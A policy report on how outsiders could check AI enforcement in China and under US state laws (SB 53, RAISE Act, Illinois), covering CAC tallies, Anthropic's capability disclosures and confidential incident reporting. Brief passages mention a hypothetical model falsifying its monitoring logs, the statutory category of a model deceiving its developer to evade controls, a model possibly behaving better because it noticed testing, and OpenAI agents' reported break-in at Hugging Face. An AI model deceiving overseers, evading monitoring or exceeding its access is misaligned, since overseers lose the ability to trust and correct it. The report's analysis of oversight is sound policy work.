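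Two of the tallies published in 2025 can be roughly checked against each other. TechNode (2025) reported on 12 June that Shanghai's office alone had removed more than 820,000 posts, penalised more than 1,400 accounts and taken down about 2,700 AI agents since late April. The national tally appeared less than two weeks later. If both offices counted the same way, Shanghai accounted for about 85 percent of all the content removed in China and about 77 percent of the AI products, but only 38 percent of the accounts. Shanghai has large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, but Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo and Baidu all have their headquarters in Beijing, and it is hard to believe that the rest of the country made only some 140,000 deletions. Perhaps Shanghai worked much harder or counted more generously. Either way, the tallies are a poor basis for comparing one year, or one office, with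 another.

### Ten cases without company names

Alongside the tallies, the CAC publishes "typical cases", summaries of a paragraph or less that describe what someone did wrong and what followed. The batch of 15 September 2026, which Xinhua carried in full, has ten cases, the last two of which concern AI. The other eight concern ordinary cybersecurity and personal data, such as a hospital that used expired security software and a property company that collected facial data from more than 5,000 customers.

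In one of the AI cases, a technology company in Sichuan ran a mini-program (a small app inside the messaging service WeChat) that offered AI chat and image generation. The company put no visible label on the AI's output, on screen or in exported files, and no hidden label in the file data identifying the provider. It had also skipped the security assessment. The authorities ordered the mini-program offline.

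The other company, in Jiangsu, ran two websites as "API relay stations". An API lets one program use another, and the sites resold access to several companies' large models through a single question-and-answer service. The company had not carried out a security assessment. The local CAC office ordered it to correct this, issued a warning and told it to deal strictly with the people responsible.

*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026), a commentary for companies, concludes from the Jiangsu case that a business that only calls someone else's model cannot assume the model's developer has met all the obligations. It adds that this may not apply to every product that calls a model.

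Both cases are weak evidence for a rival government, though. The CAC identifies each company only by province and line of business. It gives the type of penalty but never the amount, although six of the ten cases ended in fines, and it doesn't link to any decisions. The summaries mention no fine for either AI company. An outsider therefore cannot find the Sichuan mini-program to confirm that it is gone, or ask the Jiangsu company whether it received a warning. A regulator that did little enforcement could write such summaries almost as easily as one that did a lot.

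The ten cases are probably real, since it would be odd to invent details like an expired firewall licence and 73 exploitable flaws at a Henan hospital when a vague statement would serve. But they don't show how many other cases there were, or whether these ten are typical.

### Companies the CAC does name

The regulator is sometimes far more open. On 28 April 2026, two days before it announced the campaign, the CAC named three products of ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, for failing to label AI-generated content effectively. They were the video editor Jianying, the character-chat app Maoxiang (Catbox in English) and the image and video generator Jimeng, also called Dreamina (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed what the CAC called strict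 penalties on the staff responsible. The CAC gave no details of those penalties, according to Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026).

This is still the strongest kind of notice in the Chinese record because ByteDance and its staff, investors and competitors know whether it is true. Anyone can also check whether Jimeng's output is now labeled, although a label doesn't prove who required it.

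Other agencies have named leading AI developers for personal-data violations. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre listed 35 apps that had collected data illegally, including the chatbots Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). MLex's *DJI, StepFun apps among 75 flagged by China over personal-data violations* (2026) reported that a similar list of 75 apps in August 2026 included one from the AI company StepFun.

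The most severe known case involves a much smaller business. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, reports that the founder of an AI service called Alien Chat is under criminal prosecution for pornographic content that the AI generated. A prosecution should be better evidence than an administrative notice, because it has a named defendant with every reason to dispute the state's account and normally produces a court judgment. But Chinese criminal law punished pornography long before chatbots existed, so the case is weak evidence of how strictly the state applies its newer AI rules.

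### Who gets penalised

No regulator can pursue every violation, so a foreign observer needs to know how regulators choose their targets. Yin and colleagues mention the case as an example of what may happen to public AI services that skip the filing. They say the CAC may take such services down, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. This implies considerable tolerance for small unfiled services that generate no illegal content. Luo (2026) writes in *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* that enforcement of China's data laws is also becoming more targeted, with regulators concentrating on cross-border transfers, mobile apps and security incidents.

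Beijing may also go easy on the companies it most wants to succeed. Angela Huyue Zhang has similarly argued that regulators apply China's AI rules less strictly than they are written because the government also wants the industry to grow. If she is right, the companies that escape enforcement would be the developers of the most capable models, which are the ones Washington worries about.

The campaign notices are consistent with this reading but don't prove it. In the July account, leading developers appear only as good examples. The CAC credits Alibaba with better keyword blocking, Zhipu with a model that checks for users who change their intent halfway through a conversation, and DeepSeek with software that detects tampering in its training data. The September notice likewise praises ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot for tightening their review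 of training data. Yangcheng Pai, reporting on the same passage, said regulators had pressed these companies to inspect and correct themselves. Both accounts could be true, since companies under pressure also tighten their reviews, but the official text contains only the praise.

Leniency toward leading firms is hard to see because an offence that a regulator settles in private leaves no public record. Chinese cyberspace authorities summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks in 2025, according to PANews' *In 2025, the national cyberspace administration system held talks with 5,811 websites* (2026), but very few of their names have become public. In July the CAC published the full names of more than a dozen small video accounts that it had closed or silenced for passing off staged scenes as real. In the same notice it reported that local offices had summoned some small and medium-sized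 platforms, but it did not name them. In November it reported dealing with platforms where AI impersonation was especially bad, again without naming them.

Counting published penalties would not show whether regulators go easier on large companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulators publicly penalise one of ten leading developers and twenty of a thousand small ones. Large firms seem to get off lightly by number of penalties, but their penalty rate is 10 percent, against 2 percent for small firms. A fair comparison would measure penalties against violations, and only the regulator has any idea how many violations there were. The ByteDance notice shows that the biggest companies are not untouchable, but a regulator could still be willing to embarrass them over labels and unwilling to delay a model.

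### Publicity for a domestic audience

The CAC writes its notices for people in China, which answers much of this suspicion. In both the September and November notices, it gives their purpose as "warning education". A video-maker who reads that the authorities have dealt with an account for cloning a celebrity's voice learns what to avoid without needing the account's full name. Companies use the cases in the same way. Arnold & Porter's *Chinese Regulators Publish New Model Cases on Network Data Security Protection* (2026), a law firm's advisory on eight cases from Shanghai, treats them as practical guidance on how regulators read the law. Naming ByteDance two days before a campaign may have served a similar purpose, since it showed smaller companies that size was no protection.

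If the CAC publishes cases to deter violations, the missing names and amounts are not evidence that it is hiding something. But a regulator that picks cases to deter others will choose clear and memorable ones, so foreign readers can't treat the published cases as a representative sample of its enforcement. A regulator without the staff to impose many penalties would also have reason to publish a few striking ones.

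Companies that could lose money may be better judges of Chinese enforcement than foreign governments are. Yin and colleagues advise foreign businesses in China to prepare for heightened scrutiny, and describe 2026 as the start of high-stakes enforcement for AI. They deal with the regulators, and their clients would eventually notice if the danger were imaginary. But their firm sells help with compliance, which is a reason to discount their advice somewhat.

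### Reading the record from abroad

For the notices themselves, language is a bigger obstacle than access. The CAC posts them on its website and state media republish them in full, but the English versions give less detail. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports the September figures as the campaign's figures and doesn't mention that the campaign had two stages. An official who relied on it would miss the 14,000 products from the first stage, about 85 percent of the combined total. The English launch notice, Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), reduces the seven problems with AI services to one sentence about registration, safety review and training data.

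The decisions behind the notices are much harder to reach. Local offices imposed the penalties in at least nine of the ten September cases, so a foreign analyst would have to know which city's office to search, and for which company. Some Chinese local government websites do not open from foreign internet addresses. Chinese courts have also published far fewer judgments on their national database, China Judgments Online, since 2021. An analyst abroad therefore cannot count on finding the judgment even in a case like Alien Chat, and failing to find it would not mean that the court never ruled.

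### Whether any case concerns a dangerous capability

None of the cases in these notices concerns a model that could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. The seven groups of cases that the CAC published on 2 September involve distorted literary classics, false news, impersonation, violent or vulgar material, harm to children, fake online crowds and sexually explicit chatbots. The two AI cases of 15 September concern labels and missing assessments, and the CAC cites "content security" as the danger in each. One of the other eight cases involves malicious software, but a disgruntled employee had planted it in his company's app. Police cases are similar. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes fourteen, and the AI offences among them include fake videos of car crashes.

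The regulator does pay attention to such dangers. The April list included people who use AI to break into networks or destroy systems, and hosting sites that fail to deal promptly with high-risk datasets or open-source models. In July the CAC commended the developer MiniMax for detecting and blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software with its AI. This is the regulator's own account of a company's good conduct, and it would be stronger evidence if the CAC had also reported a developer that failed to block such users.

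The closest thing to a penalty of this kind in the July tally is the removal of nine open-source datasets. The CAC did not name the datasets or explain what was wrong with them. They may have contained instructions for malware, or only politically forbidden text. If the CAC had named them, anyone with an old copy could have checked the contents.

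## Safety frameworks and transparency reports published under US state laws

California's SB 53 deals almost entirely with dangers such as a model helping someone build a weapon, which none of the cases in the CAC's notices involved. A Chinese official can read the documents SB 53 requires on the companies' websites, but would still need to know which models the law covers, how much of a document outsiders can confirm, and whether California would act if a document were false.

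### What California requires companies to publish

A developer's duties under California's SB 53 depend on how much computing it uses to train a model and on its revenue. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

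| Duty or sanction | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report at release | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about following its own framework | No | Yes |
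| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

As the last row shows, a start-up with little revenue that trained a frontier model would have to publish a basic report, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so companies have no duty to report on the Pentagon's lawful use of these models, which may concern Chinese officials.

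A large developer's framework has to describe how the company defines the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, what it does when a model has them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It also covers outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The company sets the thresholds and chooses the responses itself.

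The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. An outsider can check compliance with little effort by saving a copy every week and comparing the copies. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of developers' safety frameworks, measures undisclosed changes to them. A comparison can reveal an unannounced edit, though a court might not consider the edit material.

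A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report can be part of a longer document, such as a system card, the technical and safety description that companies publish with a model. Its seven basic items, most of which a reader in Beijing could learn by opening the product, are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

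A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. These summaries are the part a rival government would care about, but they rest almost entirely on the company's word. The law does not require developers to publish the full assessments or to use outside evaluators, so a developer that used none could comply by reporting that.

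Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A Californian investigator could presumably demand that text and check whether the redactions were justified, but a foreign government cannot.

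The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Proving a violation would therefore usually require evidence of what the company knew, such as internal messages or test results. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet produced any reports. The legislature passed the original bill in June 2025. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

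The current text of New York's law, in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, its list of what reports must contain, its rules on redaction and its ban on misleading statements. The New York law requires slightly more of the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the state attorney general can sue for it.

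New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and large developers fund the office. The office can write further rules, including new publication requirements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names the company, its offices and its main owners. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file.

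The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. This will be the nearest American equivalent to the CAC's lists, but it will name companies rather than services, and a company will be listed after submitting a form, without having to pass a test. The list will at least show foreign observers which companies accept that the law applies to them.

Neither state's definition of a developer includes nationality. As written, New York's law would require a Chinese company with enough revenue and a frontier model operating in the state to produce the same documents as an American one. Beijing could then ask that company how New York treats a developer, and the answer would be much better evidence than anything on a website.

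### One disclosure, read from Beijing

A developer may publish its most revealing figures outside its transparency reports. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released data on the company's models going back to 2023. He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that each company commit not to cross certain limits until it can understand and monitor its models better. Kaplan's article makes similar kinds of claims to a transparency report, and also covers models that Anthropic has not released.

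Much of it concerns pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. A lower loss means better predictions. The article also uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Chinese readers had the main figures the same morning. At 6:35 a.m. Beijing time on 5 December, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart) published *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a long account of the article and its charts. The table lists five claims from that account.

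| Claim | What a reader in Beijing learns | Whose word it rests on | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model | Anthropic's progress sped up in 2026 | Anthropic's | Almost nothing, because the public cannot use the model as it was before reinforcement learning |
| Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the capability index and Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 | How Anthropic ranks its own products | Anthropic's | Anyone with access can run similar benchmarks, though Anthropic used its best internal settings |
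| An unreleased model scored 186.3 in November | Anthropic has a stronger model than any it sells | Anthropic's | Nothing from outside the company |
| Scores for misaligned behaviour improve from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 | The larger model behaved better in Anthropic's audit | Anthropic's | Outsiders can run their own audits of released models |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations | SB 53's report duty may not apply to most of them | Anthropic's | Nothing directly |

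Kaplan himself qualified the fourth claim. Fable 5.2 also scored highest at noticing that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved better. Admissions like this make a document more believable, but a summary written only to satisfy the law could easily omit them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so a reader can't rank them by comparing their figures.

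The third claim describes something SB 53 leaves out of public view. A transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others for use. A company can run its best model internally for months, as Anthropic was doing in November, without owing the public a report on it. (It does owe the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.)

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, an independent evaluator of AI risk, could publish its highest-level conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed which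 important evidence it could and could not discuss.

This is useful to a reader in Beijing because METR has less reason than Anthropic to flatter the company and was open about what it had to leave out. But Anthropic withheld that evidence to keep it from competitors, including Chinese developers. A Chinese official would have to trust an American organisation instead of an American company, and would probably consider that a small improvement.

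Access for outside evaluators may become routine. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. SB 53 does not require either company to do this.

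The Chinese coverage also suggests how readers abroad may interpret such disclosures. Kaplan was writing about how to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, but the headline in 机器之心 was about three generations of very powerful internal models. The article says that both leading American companies now have models clearly stronger than their public products. Someone in Beijing who already suspected a race could find support for that view in Kaplan's document, even though it is about slowing a race down.

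### Models below the threshold

If most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, those models are not frontier models under SB 53, and their transparency reports were voluntary. The law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would therefore total 1.1 × 10^26 and fall under the law.

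Anthropic's claim would therefore mean little if its figure left out reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes it. If so, the company counted computing roughly as the statute does. That count may still miss some computing, because the statute doesn't mention what a company uses for experiments or for having one model write training data for another, both of which can improve the final model.

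"Most" also implies that some models were above the threshold. If any were, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework and comply with it. The duty to publish a transparency report applies to each model separately, so the same company could release two models in the same month with reports that look identical, one required by law and the other voluntary.

An outsider usually cannot tell whether the law applies to a particular release. The law does not require a transparency report to state how much computing the model used, or even whether it is a frontier model. Safety documents also do not prove that a company had to write them, since the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. If a company releases a model without a report, a foreign observer cannot tell whether it broke the law or was exempt.

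SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines in terms of frontier models. A false statement about the dangers of a smaller model would probably fall outside the ban, though other laws against deceiving customers might apply. California may therefore be unable to use SB 53 to punish false claims in a report that a reader in Beijing relies on.

Outside estimates of computing are too rough to show whether a model crossed the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had previously guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. After the disclosure he suggested that the training might have used half as many chips as he had thought, and a 16-bit number format instead of an 8-bit one. On older chips an 8-bit operation takes about half as long, so the two changes cut the estimate to about a quarter, or 7.5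 × 10^25. The statute counts operations equally in every format. Even an intelligence service that knew exactly how many chips a company had used, and for how long, could misjudge the total by a factor of two if it didn't know the format, and so place a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

McCandlish thinks a rule based only on a training threshold of 10^26 FLOPs misses some capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese technology report, he said Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other companies because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. Since the rule would likely burden Anthropic more than its rivals, its claims in support of the rule are somewhat more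 believable, although they also make it look efficient.

A threshold of 10^25 operations would make it easier for outsiders to judge which models are covered. Suppose a model took 7.5 × 10^25 operations to train and outside estimates could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. The estimates would range from about 1.9 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, so outsiders could not tell whether the present law covers the model, but they would know that it exceeded 10^25. The remaining doubtful cases would mostly be smaller models.

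Testing the finished model's capabilities might work better still. According to 机器之心's summary of Kaplan's argument, a company could make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a good loss figure. Making a model look less capable would mean selling a worse product or lying, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie. Loss can also rank models wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower capability score (137 against 149). A foreign government could also run capability tests itself on any model it can use.

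By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether the state should update its definition of a covered model. Among other things, the department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

### What the attorney general's silence could mean

The leading companies published similar documents before the law required them to, so a developer that started publishing only after the law took effect would be better evidence of enforcement. A fall in undisclosed changes to frameworks after January 2026 would also be better evidence.

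The law is hard to enforce partly because companies write the standard they must meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as violating one's own framework "remains legally unclear". A company that promises to "consider" outside testing can hardly violate that promise, while one that promises a specific test before every release could be in breach within a month. The law therefore gives companies some reason to promise less. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small, at about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company it could apply to.

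*California Just Built an AI Enforcement Unit* (Ho, 2026), a blog post for businesses, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an AI oversight programme on 17 February 2026 and describes it as having investigators, legal staff and subpoena power. Bonta was then investigating Elon Musk's company xAI because its Grok model had generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Much like the Chinese cases, that investigation concerned harmful content, so it reveals little about whether the office would examine a company's assessment of biological weapons risk.

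Apart from the state's suit against OpenAI in November 2026, reports of formal action against a developer over catastrophic risk are hard to find. If there have been no others, several explanations are possible. The companies may have complied, or the attorney general may have resolved problems by private letter. An investigation may still be under way, because cases about what a company knew take a long time to build. The office may lack the technical staff to judge the quality of risk assessments. Many of the models may also have been exempt.

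A year without a public enforcement case is only weak evidence of lax enforcement, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose California has five large developers, and a diligent attorney general would have a 10 percent chance of bringing a public case against each of them in a given year, while a negligent one would never bring a case. Under a diligent attorney general, 59 percent of years (0.9^5) would still pass without a case. By Bayes' rule, an observer who began 50 percent confident that California was diligent would be about 37 percent confident after one such year. If slow investigations reduced the chance per company to 5 percent in the first year, the observer would be about 44 percent confident.

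The absence of public enforcement would be stronger evidence if outsiders could identify a violation. If a large developer publicly admitted that a model was above the threshold and released it without a report, and California took no public action for a year, a Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that the state was not enforcing that part of the law. Such a clear case is unlikely because the coverage rule is vague.

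### Federal attempts to override state laws

Beijing also cannot be sure how long these laws will last. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In a note to clients, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the law firm Skadden warned that the Justice Department might challenge the act.

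The order did not repeal any state law, and a federal agency that wants to stop California or New York from enforcing its law would generally have to persuade a court. Congress could override these laws by statute, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but the three main frontier AI bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

For a Chinese analyst, the order is evidence that the White House considers state AI laws in general a burden on the industry. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 constrains anyone, because the president signed it three weeks before the law took effect, so it could not have been a reaction to enforcement.

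## Confidential incident reports and whistleblower reports

SB 53 also requires developers to report any serious incident they discover to the state of California, and employees who think their company is hiding a danger can go to the attorney general. A regulator would act on reports like these, so a rival government could learn much more about enforcement from them than from a company's website. But the law keeps nearly all of them confidential. Outsiders will get only two summaries a year, without company names, starting in 2027.

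*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) first outlined this approach. Californian officials do the checking, so Beijing would have to take their word for the result.

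### From the developer to Cal OES

Suppose a developer finds that one of its frontier models has been falsifying the logs that staff use to monitor it. The company first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
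2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. A company would not have to report a spy's theft of the weights of the most capable American model unless the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI apparently did not have to report its agents' break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, mainly because the break-in injured nobody. The falsified logs could qualify as deception, but the company is the first to judge whether they "materially" increase the risk.

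If the company decides that an incident qualifies for reporting, it has fifteen days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. The reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A few sentences could be enough. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police.

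Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where companies and members of the public can file confidential reports. Officials must review the companies' reports and may review the public's. Cal OES or the attorney general can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety or national security. The list doesn't include foreign governments, so any alert to China would presumably have to come from the federal government.

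The report is exempt from California's public records law. The legislature justified the exemption by saying that releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Companies do not have to report every incident to Cal OES. SB 53 only encourages them to report incidents involving models below the 10^26 threshold, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below it. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for military work. Cal OES can let companies satisfy the reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, even one that does not require a report to California. As with SB 53's other duties, only large developers risk a civil penalty for failing to report.

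### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 does not require a public report on a model that a company uses only internally, but large developers must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and gives the state in writing. That schedule does not need the state's approval, so to object to annual summaries, California would have to argue that a year was unreasonable.

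Because companies must summarise "any" assessment, one that made no assessment during a quarter has nothing to summarise. It could still be in breach if its published framework had promised an assessment for that quarter.

Outsiders will learn even less about these summaries than about incidents. Cal OES may give access only to staff who specifically need the information. The provision that lets officials pass incident and employee reports to the federal government does not mention the summaries, and the annual report will not cover them. A foreign reader will not know how many summaries arrived, or whether an official read one and objected.

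Companies can still publish their own summaries, since the confidentiality rules bind the state. A published summary would still be the company's own account, but publishing one that differed from the summary on file would be risky because Cal OES could compare the two.

### What employees can report

Incident reports depend on companies admitting to problems, so SB 53 protects some employees who report what their company has not. These "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition includes a biosecurity tester but not a salesperson who overhears that a test went badly. It may also exclude an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties.

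SB 53's whistleblower protections are part of California's Labor Code, so they apply only to people whose employment contracts are governed by California law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A tester in a company's London office would probably not be covered. One critic told the San Francisco Public Press that legislators had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people in certain parts of a company (*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

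Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they do not have to be right.

Other employees can still report violations under an older California whistleblower law. Covered employees are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. The danger can come from a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, so an employee can sometimes warn the state about a model whose incidents the company has no duty to report.

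The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists, foreign officials, and Cal OES are not on that list. Anyone can use the Cal OES portal, but an employee who wants the new protection is safer reporting to the attorney general.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. This makes it harder for directors to claim later that they were not told.

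Companies may not retaliate against covered employees for protected reports, or make them sign contracts that forbid such reports. An employee who sues must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in, for example, a dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation, and the order stays in force during an appeal. In deciding whether to issue the order, the court considers whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from reporting. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

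The state still has to assess the reports that these rules bring in. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that when an insider warns that a model could help make a biological weapon, someone in the attorney general's office must be able to understand and test the warning. The office has said it is hiring an AI expert. The contributor list in *Trust but Verify* shows that one of its writers now works at Cal OES, which is a small sign of expertise there too. Hiring is one of the few parts of this system that a foreign observer can follow from public sources, but it shows only that the state is preparing to enforce the law.

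### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act copies California's definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois has since passed a similar law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's incident and whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

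| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident rules in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | Cal OES | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
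| Whistleblower rules in the AI law | Yes | No | Yes |

(The Illinois deadlines and recipients come from Wilson Sonsini, a law firm.)

New York's 72-hour reporting period can start before a company is sure an incident has occurred, because the New York State Senate text requires only enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has. New York's office must also agree to any change in the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries, and companies that report under a federal rule must send the office a copy at the same time. The office can share reports and summaries with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The act does not define that phrase, but New York seems unlikely to use it to share reports with the Chinese government.

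Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. But New York's general labour law protects private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so an engineer in New York may have broader protection than one in San Francisco.

No single federal law protects whistleblowers across the private sector. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) rates the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, as the strongest proposal. The bill would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. They would not have to show that anything illegal had happened or that the danger was as great as California's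 SB 53 requires.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The amendment would become law only if the final bill includes it. The draft Great American AI Act also has whistleblower protections.

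*House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a 25 June proposal in Congress that would require developers to report a model's dangerous capabilities, whereas SB 53 mostly requires reports after harm has occurred. Under such a rule, a government would receive far more reports, and a year without any would look suspicious.

### What a number in an annual report could show

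From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from covered employees. Both annual reports go to the legislature and the governor. The law does not require either office to publish its report, but reports to the California legislature are normally public. Starting in 2028, New York's office must produce a similar report on incidents.

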